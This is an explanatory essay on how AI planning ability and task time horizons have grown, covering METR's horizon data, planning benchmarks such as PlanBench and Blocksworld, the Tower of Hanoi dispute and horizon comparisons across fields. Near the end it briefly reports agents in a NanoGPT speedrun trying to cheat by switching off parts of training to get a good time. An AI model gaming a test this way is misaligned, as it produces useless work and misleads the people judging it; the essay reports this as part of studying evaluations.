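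| | Passes the one-hour version | Passes the two-hour version | Passes the one-hour version twice in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 90% | 81% | 81% |
| Hard task | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Average | 50% | 41% | 41% |

Averaged over both tasks, half of all attempts fail in the first hour, but only 18% of the remaining attempts fail in the second. The hazard seems to drop sharply, although it is constant for each task. Nearly all attempts at the hard task fail in the first hour, so most attempts that reach the second hour are at the easy one.

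Suppose instead that the two tasks are equally hard, and that the agent has a 50% chance of getting through the first hour of each without failing and, if it does, an 82% chance of getting through the second. The hazard now really does fall, but the average success rates are again 50% and 41%, so we can't tell this case from the other using averages alone, however much data we have.

Running each task twice can show whether the two tasks are equally hard. If they are, the agent passes the one-hour version in both runs 25% of the time. If one is easy and the other hard, it does so 41% of the time, because an agent that has passed once was probably doing the easy task and is likely to pass it again.

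The example also illustrates Zhao's general test for whether the hazard changes during a task. With a constant hazard, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once, which is why both averages in the table are 41%. Passing the short task twice is less likely than passing the long one once if the hazard falls during a task, and more likely if it rises. In Zhao's version of the Weibull model, where k now describes the hazard within each task, passing a task twice is as likely as passing a task 2^(1/k) times as long once.

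METR runs every agent several times on each task, so Zhao could apply the test to METR's data. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. On the original suite, Opus 4.5 was as likely to pass a task in both of two runs as it was to pass a task about 1.35 times as long in a single run, with an interval from 1.1 to 1.7. If the hazard were constant, the second task would be 2 times as long. The other four leading models on that suite also had intervals entirely below 2, which suggests rising hazards.

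The second finding, that hazards rise, is fragile. Zhao's method assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed, and that long tasks have the same spread of difficulty as short ones. On METR's January 2026 suite, the evidence for rising hazards disappears if the analysis uses only tasks that METR timed people on. METR's data also never include the same task at two lengths, so an apparently rising hazard could mean that errors compound, or that tasks which take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for an AI. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao then checked. The negative result, that averages can't reveal the hazard within a task, is much safer because the two-task example is enough to show it.

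Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote about averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty. His original mechanism might therefore be right for each task, even though a single half-life per system is wrong for METR's collection of tasks. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes rules out the simple conversion from a 50% horizon to an 80% one, but it doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

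### What this says about planning

Nguyen and Fithian found that when METR's agents repeat a task, the outcome is usually the same every time. This also counts against the idea that the agents fail mostly through random slips. If every step of every task carried the same small risk, an agent would pass a task near its horizon on some runs and fail it on others. An agent that fails a task on all six attempts is missing something it needs. That could be a workable plan, but it could just as well be a piece of knowledge or the skill for one step.

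Execution still matters, because the models that Sinha and colleagues tested failed even when given a perfect plan. Larger models lasted longer without having to plan better, so a rising horizon doesn't necessarily mean better planning. To separate the causes of failure, Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths, running each version repeatedly, and planting errors to see whether the agents recover. Supplying a correct plan in half of those runs would show how much of the failure comes from planning.

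How much planning matters also depends on how reliable the work has to be. If results are easy to check, a 50% success rate can be useful, because the agent can try again. With independent attempts, five tries at a 50% task give a 97% chance of at least one success. But if the 50% is an average of 90% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, five tries succeed only 70% of the time, because most of the hard tasks still fail and need a different approach.

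Many plans allow only one attempt, and for these the 99% horizon is more relevant. It lags the 50% horizon by about six doublings if the hazard is constant and by about ten under the Weibull curve in the table. With a doubling time of seven months, the delay is about three and a half years in the first case and six years in the second. The choice of success rate can also change which model looks better. Opus 4.5 set METR's record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was shorter than the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

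Longer projects require more reliability at each stage. A plan with ten stages, each with an 80% chance of success, has an 11% chance of finishing without a failure. If each stage had a 99% chance, the plan would have a 90% chance. An agent with less reliable stages could still finish the project, but only if it noticed each failure in time and changed the plan.

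## What direct tests of planning show

Planning researchers can separate planning from execution more directly than METR's long tasks allow. They ask a language model only for a plan, and a program checks whether the plan would work. They have done this since 2022, so there are now several generations of models to compare.

### A Blocksworld problem and how to check it

Most of these tests include Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. One example in *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) starts with a red block on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one. The goal is to get orange on top of red, and the shortest plan has four actions.

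| Action | What must be true first | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange, nothing is on yellow, the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow, nothing is on orange |
| Put yellow down | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table, nothing is on orange, the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
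| Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange, nothing is on red | Orange is on red, the hand is empty |

The checking program keeps a list of everything that is currently true. Before each action, it checks that list for the conditions in the middle column and rejects the plan if one is missing. Otherwise it updates the list. After the last action, it checks whether the list includes the goal. A plan that began by picking up the orange block would fail immediately because the yellow block is on top of it. GPT-4's plan for this problem passed, although it had six actions and moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. PlanBench tests separately whether a model can find an optimal plan.

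In Blocksworld, four blocks can stand in 73 arrangements and ten blocks in almost 59 million, so trying everything soon becomes hopeless. But anyone who only needs a valid plan can avoid the search by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block. A careful person could solve a 400-block problem this way without looking ahead, so a model's success on a huge problem may show that it knows this method and can follow it for a long time.

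### PlanBench and the argument about retrieval

PlanBench's main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 34% of them and the older InstructGPT-3 solved 7%. PlanBench also tests replanning. The model gets a partly completed plan, is told that the block in the hand has ended up on top of another block, and has to write a new plan from there. GPT-4 succeeded in 48% of these cases, a higher rate than when it planned from scratch, perhaps because some of the work was already done. The benchmark's creators kept testing new models on the 600 problems, but only on writing plans from scratch, so there is no comparable series of results for replanning.

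Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and one of PlanBench's creators, thinks language models produce plans by approximate retrieval. On this view, a model recalls text that resembles a solution and adapts it, without working out what each action would lead to. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argues that training a model on more plans only turns planning into a memory task, much as people turn a deliberate skill into a habit.

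*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argues that the models can still be useful for planning. It proposes letting the model suggest plans while a separate program checks them and sends back the errors. This kind of system solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems.

His best evidence came from disguised PlanBench problems, in which misleading words or random strings replace names such as "unstack" and "table". The rules are the same, and a classical planner uses only the rules, so it does equally well on the original and disguised problems. By September 2024 the best ordinary language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 63% of the original problems, but no ordinary language model reached 5% on the disguised ones. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised words back, GPT-4 solved only 10%.

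OpenAI's o1-preview, trained to reason at length before answering, did much better on both. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it within a week of its release (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024). It solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those disguised with misleading words and 37.3% of a new set disguised with random strings. Retrieval can't easily explain the 37.3%, because the strings were new and earlier models had scored zero. But the score fell by 60 percentage points when only the vocabulary changed, which wouldn't happen to a system that worked purely from the rules.

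o1-preview also did badly on bigger problems. It solved 24% of 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 actions, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. When the goal was impossible, it identified this in only 27% of cases and wrote out a full plan in 54%. Running the model cost about $42 per hundred problems. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in an average of about a quarter of a second each.

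### Frontier models against classical planners

A year later, the gap with classical planners had closed on much harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 actions. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core.

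The table compares two models with Scorpion Maidu, the classical planner that solved the most problems. The last column covers the versions of the problems in which random strings replaced all the names.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches around allergies) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
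| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (coordinating planetary rovers) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 problems | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

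Scores rose sharply between model generations. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, and GPT-4.1 solved 20, all of them undisguised. GPT-5 solved 205, including a lift problem that took a valid plan of 1,729 actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu, which is too small a lead to settle which is better, especially with one attempt per problem. Still, it is remarkable that a system not built as a planner roughly matched a competition winner.

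The models' strengths and weaknesses fit the idea that they are good at finding a recipe and sticking to it. Corrêa and his co-authors note that the models do best in domains with repetitive patterns of action, such as Spanner and Childsnack. In Blocksworld, Gemini's written reasoning often follows the recipe of putting every block on the table first. This approach is riskier in Sokoban, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck there permanently. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15 Sokoban problems, although Gemini solved 40 more problems than GPT-5 overall, 28 of them in Blocksworld and Floortile.

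Kambhampati's objection is much weaker than it was. When the words were disguised, GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Recognising the domains doesn't seem to explain Gemini's success. It recognised four of them despite the disguise, for instance identifying Sokoban from its grid and pushing rules, and could then have relied on what it had read about them. But it solved about 7% fewer problems in those four domains and 5% fewer in the rest, so it did no better where it recognised the domain.

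He could still reply that the models retrieve general procedures and apply them to new problems. That is probably true of many of these results, and people solve most familiar problems the same way. But this reply makes the retrieval argument much weaker, because choosing the right procedure for an unfamiliar set of rules and applying it correctly for hundreds of steps is a good part of what we normally call planning. He would still be right that such a success is little evidence of how models would handle problems for which no procedure exists.

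A Google DeepMind experiment gives an idea of how far a procedure can take a model. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, generated Blocksworld problems in which each goal block starts in a different tower. The cheapest plan then has a simple formula:

cost = 2 × (blocks lying on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1).

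Removing each block in the way takes two actions, as does moving each goal block after the first into place. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks. LAMA, a widely used classical planner, could not get past about 25. The planners had only 60 seconds per problem, and they had to search for solutions that a short program written for Blocksworld could find immediately.

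When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, the order of the moves mattered more. Gemini still found valid plans for about 58% of problems, but the share it solved with the shortest possible plan fell from 21% to 10%, and valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary. The 21% fits poorly with the paper's statement that the model tracks the optimum with near-perfect precision, since most of the valid plans weren't optimal even in the easier version. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model has learned an efficient strategy for the simple case and falls back on a cruder one when that strategy doesn't apply.

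A plan can also fail for reasons that have little to do with choosing actions. *SokoBench* (2026) uses simplified Sokoban puzzles set in straight corridors, which leave hardly any choice of moves. Reasoning models still struggled when the goal was more than 25 to 30 moves ahead. They lost count, forgot which positions they had already visited and made illegal moves. Giving them planning software helped only slightly. Models of roughly the same period could write valid plans hundreds of actions long for problems with named blocks, but a long corridor mostly tests whether a model can count identical squares.

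### Two abilities inside one score

A single planning score could rise when only one skill improves, if tracking the effects of actions and seeing which goals are reachable are different skills. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in the results of small open models (up to 27 billion parameters) on 1,040 planning questions. The questions were of eight types, including which actions are possible now, what an action would change, and which facts must become true at some point in any successful plan.

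Like Nguyen and Fithian, they used item-response theory, but they compared versions that gave each model between one and four abilities. The version that best balanced fit against complexity had two, which it combined by multiplication:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each is needed to answer the question, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the first probability rises from 50% to 95% while the second stays at 30%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 15% to 28.5%, but can't exceed 30%.

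Larger models, and models that reasoned in writing, were better at checking which actions are allowed and working out their immediate effects. Neither size nor written reasoning helped much with working out what can be reached at all and what every route to the goal must pass through. Software that made the models keep files of visited positions and dead ends didn't raise overall accuracy for seven of the eight models that could use it.

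This is the most direct evidence against treating a rising planning score as a general improvement in planning, since the second ability is much closer to look-ahead than the first. But it comes from models far weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it compares models of different sizes rather than models from different years. We don't know whether the leading models have the same bottleneck. Their lack of progress in Sokoban is consistent with it, but Gemini's gains on Floortile are harder to reconcile with it.

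### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a much more pessimistic result in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that they could gradually make harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need at least 255.

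The models solved small towers, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also started to write less reasoning, although they were far from their length limit. Most surprisingly, they failed at about the same number of disks even when they were given the solution algorithm and only had to follow it.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, argues that the test was at fault because the models ran out of room to answer. It quotes one that broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen assumes that a model writes out the complete sequence again at every step, which takes roughly 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)² tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for n disks. That is about 20,000 tokens for six disks and 81,000 for seven. The Apple team had allowed 64,000, so on this estimate the models should have failed at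 about the point where they did.

The Apple team's reply is convincing on this point. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks, around move 100 of about 1,000. A model that was only running out of tokens should make correct moves until it stops. Two replications also count against Lawsen's explanation. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that it wouldn't run short of tokens, and it still failed at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested the puzzle and also concluded that token limits weren't the main cause.

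The critics were right about another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own is there too. With a boat for three, this is impossible for more than five pairs, but the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing at six or more. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair crossing takes up to 200 moves but can be solved by repeating the same pattern, while the smaller puzzles have very few legal routes.

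The Apple team has since dropped the unsolvable cases and now emphasises that the models it tested mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. This is better evidence of bad planning than the Tower of Hanoi results, because an 11-move solution is too short for its length to explain the failure. The limit isn't general, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-person boat, a version that can be solved only for up to three pairs.

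The collapse at around eight disks was therefore real for the models of 2025, but it probably wasn't a failure to plan. A model that fails even when given the algorithm has trouble executing it, as Sinha and colleagues found when they supplied the plan for adding numbers. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this by asking for only the first few moves of a ten-disk puzzle, varying how many, and shuffling the disks' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy fell along the curve we would expect if small random errors were accumulating.

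Small errors also explain why the collapse looks so sudden. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of finishing without a mistake. A model that gets 99.73% of moves right would finish six disks 84% of the time, eight disks 50% of the time and ten disks 6% of the time, with no change in how it works. The Apple team objects that removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words didn't prevent the collapse. This rules out random sampling as the cause, but a model can make unpredictable slips without it.

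*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took the same diagnosis further. It reports that single models can reliably handle only five or six disks, but that a system that splits the task into small steps completed more than a million moves, enough for 20 disks, without a mistake. This help with execution shouldn't have been enough if the models had lacked a workable plan.

### Unfamiliar games and simulated businesses

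All these puzzles come with complete rules, but most real planning is done without them, and a planner often has to act to find out what its actions do. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system into small games without instructions. The system has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal, then reach the goal. People can solve all of the games.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the start of September. These figures use the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. On the same day as its 62.7% result, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view.

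Progress here has been much faster than on METR's chart, and on a task that people had cited as a weakness of language models. ARC-AGI-3 also tests planning more fully than Blocksworld does, because a player who guesses the rules wrong has to notice and change course. But the score combines exploring, working out rules, remembering and planning. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% came from the software around the model, so at least a third of the possible score depended on something other than Astra's ability to choose a good sequence of moves. We can't tell how much of the rise since March has the same cause.

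Business simulations test whether an agent can keep a plan going. In Vending-Bench, run by the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and must run a vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. In the first version, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried it ended with about $840. But the model's worst run made no profit. Failures typically began with a small mistake, such as assuming that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. Some agents then stopped selling and spent the rest of the run making increasingly strange complaints.

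To avoid these failures, the agent only had to check the stock and try again, which is the simplest kind of plan revision. Later models have been much steadier. In the second version, which simulates a full year, Claude Opus 4.5 finished with about $5,000 and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with about $8,000. However, profit is a poor measure of planning because an agent can also increase it by bargaining harder or choosing better prices.

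### Look-ahead inside the network

A model that writes out its reasoning can plan in that text, as people do on paper. It is a separate question whether it can also look ahead within the network before it writes anything. Language models produce one token at a time, but that doesn't rule out looking further ahead.

Rhyming verse offers a simple way to check whether a language model plans. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a model completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model could improvise, writing the second line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads there. The paper counts the behavior as planning only if the network represents the later word at an earlier position and that representation affects the words in between.

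Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found look-ahead in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is good evidence of look-ahead because changing the intended ending also changed the words leading up to it, but the model was planning only one line of verse ahead.

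Networks may also contain planning knowledge that doesn't show up in their answers. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read a model's internal activity and predict whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own verdicts were right 50% of the time. For much larger problems, Bohnet and colleagues found signs in Gemini's written reasoning that it simulates the moves one after another. They leave open whether an internal map of the towers also helps.

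A study from June 2026 measured time horizons for models that had to answer without any written reasoning. The horizons grew, but they took several times longer to double than METR's. So agents' rapid progress seems to depend heavily on working things out in text, and much less on a growing capacity to plan far ahead inside the network. The agents' planning is still real, since few people could plan a month's work in their heads either. But this reliance on text means that planning ability could depend on how much written reasoning a company is willing to pay for and how well the model uses it.

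### Whether planning has a doubling time

None of the tests that isolate planning has a fitted doubling time comparable to METR's. One obstacle is that most of them report the percentage of problems solved, which can't exceed 100%. ARC-AGI-3's best score doubled seven times in about six months, from 0.50% to 62.7%, and can't double again. On the 360 competition problems, GPT-5 solved ten times as many as GPT-4.1, which came out less than four months earlier. That would be a doubling every five weeks, but the increase from GPT-5's 205 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 is only a quarter of a doubling, and neither change helps predict how many the next model will solve.

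Researchers could avoid the ceiling by measuring a planning horizon. They would give each generation of models increasingly large problems and find the plan length at which half of the answers are valid, as METR does with the time tasks take humans. The published Blocksworld results allow a crude guess at how fast this horizon has grown. In September 2024, o1-preview solved nearly all problems of up to 16 actions and a quarter of those between 20 and 40, so its 50% point was probably around 20. Fourteen months later, Gemini 3 Pro was solving problems with 100 goal blocks, which need roughly 750 actions by the cost formula. That is about five doublings, or one every three months.

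This is close to METR's recent figures but doesn't confirm them, because it compares two models on two different sets of problems, and the later set suits the recipe that Gemini uses. The same method might show little growth on Sokoban, where GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same number of problems. Plan length is also a doubtful measure of difficulty. In River Crossing, moving 100 pairs in a large boat was easier than moving five in a small one. In puzzles with a known recipe, such as the Tower of Hanoi, a longer horizon would mostly mean fewer slips, so we would again be measuring execution.

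To establish a convincing trend, researchers would have to test several years of models on the same problems, ones that can't be solved without look-ahead, both with and without disguised words. They would also have to track how well models revise plans, which nobody seems to have done since PlanBench's early results. METR's open-ended task of designing evaluations also requires look-ahead, but its grades can't be converted into doublings. The direct tests so far show that language models went from almost no ability to plan on formal problems to matching good classical planners within about two years. They don't show that this ability grows at a steady rate, and the results from Sokoban and from Huang and colleagues' small models suggest that some parts of it may be growing much more slowly than others.

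## Whether the trend holds in other fields and in real work

Bengio's forecast is about planning in general, while METR's tasks come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. If time horizons in other fields are shorter but grow equally fast, AI will reach human level in those fields later. If they grow more slowly, the gap with software will widen every year, and extending METR's trend won't show when AI will reach human level in those fields.

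### Horizons from other benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons in nine domains using benchmarks built by others. Some include records of how long people took on the tasks, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

When a benchmark publishes results for each task, METR can fit its usual curve. When only the average score is available, it can look for the horizon h at which the curve would predict that average:

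S = (1/n) × Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−β·log₂(h/tᵢ))),

where S is the score, n the number of tasks and tᵢ the human time for each. One score can't determine both h and the slope β, so the slope has to be assumed or borrowed. This matters a lot when the tasks are all about the same length. The AIME, an American school mathematics contest, allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. A model that solves 80% of them has a horizon of about an hour if β is 0.6, but almost five hours if β is 0.3, even though no problem in the contest takes anywhere near that long.

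METR's results for mid-2025 were roughly as follows.

| Field | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes, or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | About 2 minutes | Similar |
| Tesla's driver-assistance software | Roughly similar to software | About 20 months |

Models could also answer most questions about hour-long videos, but METR doubted that a time horizon was the right measure there, because watching the video takes a person an hour whether the question is easy or hard.

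Computer use has by far the lowest horizon in the table, although its tasks aren't hard for people. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that people score about 73% on OSWorld, a set of simple jobs such as changing a setting, and take a median of 112 seconds. The best systems at the time scored a little over 40%. Yet models could find a fact in a text that would take most people days to read. Horizons are measured in the time people take, so a task that involves a lot of reading counts as longer than one that involves a few clicks, however hard each is for a model.

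Growth rates can agree even when levels are so different. If a model's horizon in some field is always a fixed fraction c of its software horizon, then

log₂ H(field) = log₂ c + log₂ H(software),

which has the same slope. A fixed fraction is plausible where the same general-purpose models take all the tests and each generation improves at everything. Tesla's software is a separate system with its own training data, so there was less reason to expect it to keep pace.

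A short horizon in a field delays human-level planning much less than slow growth does. Closing a hundredfold gap takes 6.6 doublings, which is a little over two years at one doubling every four months. But in five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows only eightfold, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold. Most of METR's comparison suggests that the lagging fields have short horizons rather than slow growth. However, the comparison can only cover fields that have benchmarks, and people build benchmarks where answers are easy to check. It leaves out negotiating, teaching and managing people, where planning has to take account of what other people will do.

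### Office work and cyber attacks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) comes closer to ordinary jobs, using more than 17,000 evaluations in which workers judged AI output on text-based tasks from their own occupations. In the spring of 2024, models did an acceptable job on about half of the tasks that take people three to four hours. By the summer of 2025, that share had risen to about 65%. The 2024 result implies a horizon of three to four hours on these tasks, some fifty times the four minutes METR measured for GPT-4 on software tasks.

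The title refers to two ways AI could take over work. In a crashing wave, models suddenly master tasks of a certain length that they used to fail. In a rising tide, success improves gradually across tasks of all lengths. METR's steep success curves resemble the wave, while the workers' evaluations resemble the tide, because success fell only gently as tasks got longer.

A doubling time means very little when the curve is that flat. The rise from 50% to 65% adds 0.62 to the logarithm of the odds. On a curve with METR's typical slope of 0.6 per doubling, this is about one doubling in 15 months. On a curve with a slope of 0.1, the same improvement is about six doublings, or one every two and a half months. The success rate is therefore the better measure for office work, and it was rising steadily but not explosively.

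The study still predicts widespread disruption, because workers can't easily protect themselves by moving to text-based tasks that are harder for AI when AI is improving at those too. It also notes that many jobs combine writing with physical or interpersonal tasks, which language models do less well. Little of this concerns planning, because a worker who asks a model for a report has already decided that the report is needed.

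The best independent check on METR's growth rate comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models with its own tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the length of cyber tasks models can complete unassisted, measured by how long a human expert would need, doubles roughly every eight months. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and half by the time of the report. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete tasks typically requiring more than ten years of experience.

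AISI later shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded both trends. The revision raised the implied growth from 2.8-fold a year to almost sixfold. As with METR's estimates, a few strong new models were enough to change the estimated rate.

Two organisations using different tasks therefore found exponential growth at similar speeds, and both saw it get faster, so METR's trend probably isn't an accident of its task suite. But cybersecurity is one of the fields METR already covers, and success in it is unusually easy to check, because an attacker either gets into the system or doesn't.

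### What makes a task messy

METR scored its own tasks for messiness to estimate how much they overstate the models' ability. A task gets one point for each of 16 features common in real work. Some concern the goal, such as when nobody has explained how the result will be judged or the solver has no way to verify it. Others concern the surroundings, which may change while the solver is working, contain rivals who exploit any weakness, or require coordination with someone in real time. A task also gets points for limited resources, mistakes that can't be undone, information the solver has to find, and situations unlike anything in the solver's experience.

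METR found that success rates fall by about 8 percentage points for each extra point on its messiness scale. That rate can't hold indefinitely, since seven extra points would take a task from 50% to below zero. Measured in odds, a drop from 50% to 42% is about the same as the drop from half a doubling of task length at the typical slope. METR's tasks average 3.2 points, and it estimates that writing a good research paper would score 9 to 15. If each extra point kept having the same effect as half a doubling, the time horizon for such research would be between 7 and 60 times shorter than METR's headline figure. Nobody has tested this, because no task in the suite scored above 8.

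The growth rate was about the same on messier tasks. Todd concludes that AI is still on track to handle messy work, but will take longer to do so. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, however, doesn't rule out meaningfully slower growth on the tasks a company would have to automate to replace its software engineers.

That caution is reasonable, because a total score counts all 16 features equally. Few tasks in METR's suite involve rivals or mistakes with serious consequences, so the measured effect must come mainly from other features, such as unclear scoring. Models could have improved at following vague instructions but not at dealing with rivals or protecting a budget, and METR's messiness trend would look the same.

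### Passing the tests and doing the job

A program that scores a task checks only what its author thought to check. METR measured how much this leaves out on SWE-bench Verified, where an AI system passes if its change to a piece of software makes a set of automatic tests succeed. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review changes that had passed, and found that they would have rejected about half.

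The maintainers also rejected some of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted. METR's figure of about half corrects for this. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to reviewers' comments. Some of the rejected changes may have needed only one round of feedback to be accepted, so the result is better evidence of how the models work unsupervised than of what they could do with a reviewer.

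A rejection rate of this size shortens a horizon far more than one might expect. If maintainers accept 60% of passing work at every task length, an agent has to pass the tests 83% of the time to produce acceptable work half the time. With a slope of 0.6, that makes its 50% horizon more than six times shorter. If they accept only 50%, even an agent that passed every test would produce acceptable work just half the time, so it would have no meaningful 50% horizon. An 80% horizon requires maintainers to accept more than four fifths of passing work.

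METR's expenditure horizon compares what people and agents achieve for the same money, so it needs no pass mark. The Decoder compares the agents' horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, which ranged from $0 to $3,300, with METR's estimate that people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the whole contest. The best agent's horizon was a little over 1% of that.

The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end. This produced a good time in the test but would have been useless in practice. A human referee caught it, though a timer alone would have rewarded it. METR points out that the experiment leaves out the most common arrangement, in which a person decides when to use the AI. That combination should in theory beat both people and agents working alone, although in some of METR's earlier work it did worse than people without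 AI. The six models also did not include the newest ones, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came too late for the trial.

### Naam's comparison

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) was the first publication to show people outside the AI companies how often agents succeed at the research tasks that employees actually give them. It reports monthly success rates from January to July 2026, grouped by how long each task would take a person. OpenAI extended the series to October in a November follow-up post that used a revised method. Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covers only a single period.

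In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer and investor Naam uses these data to argue that the benchmark charts are badly wrong about real work. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

For the benchmark estimates, he converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 80% horizons, counting every five points as a doubling. This gives about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the companies' internal figures. He adds that the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very fast progress by the AI Futures Project, overestimates real task lengths more than a hundredfold.

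Naam knows that exponential growth can quickly close a gap of this size. His case against the forecasts depends on his further claim that the gap is widening. He argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart predicts.

He also acknowledges that METR and the AI 2027 team expected a gap. METR's hours measure how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster, though factors of 33 and 41 are well above that.

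### How far the two horizons measure the same thing

OpenAI's figures come from an AI classifier that uses records of employees' sessions with coding agents to estimate how long a person would have needed and whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI drops sessions whose outcome is uncertain, and its September chart also leaves out points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. METR's figures come from a fixed set of tasks that a program scores.

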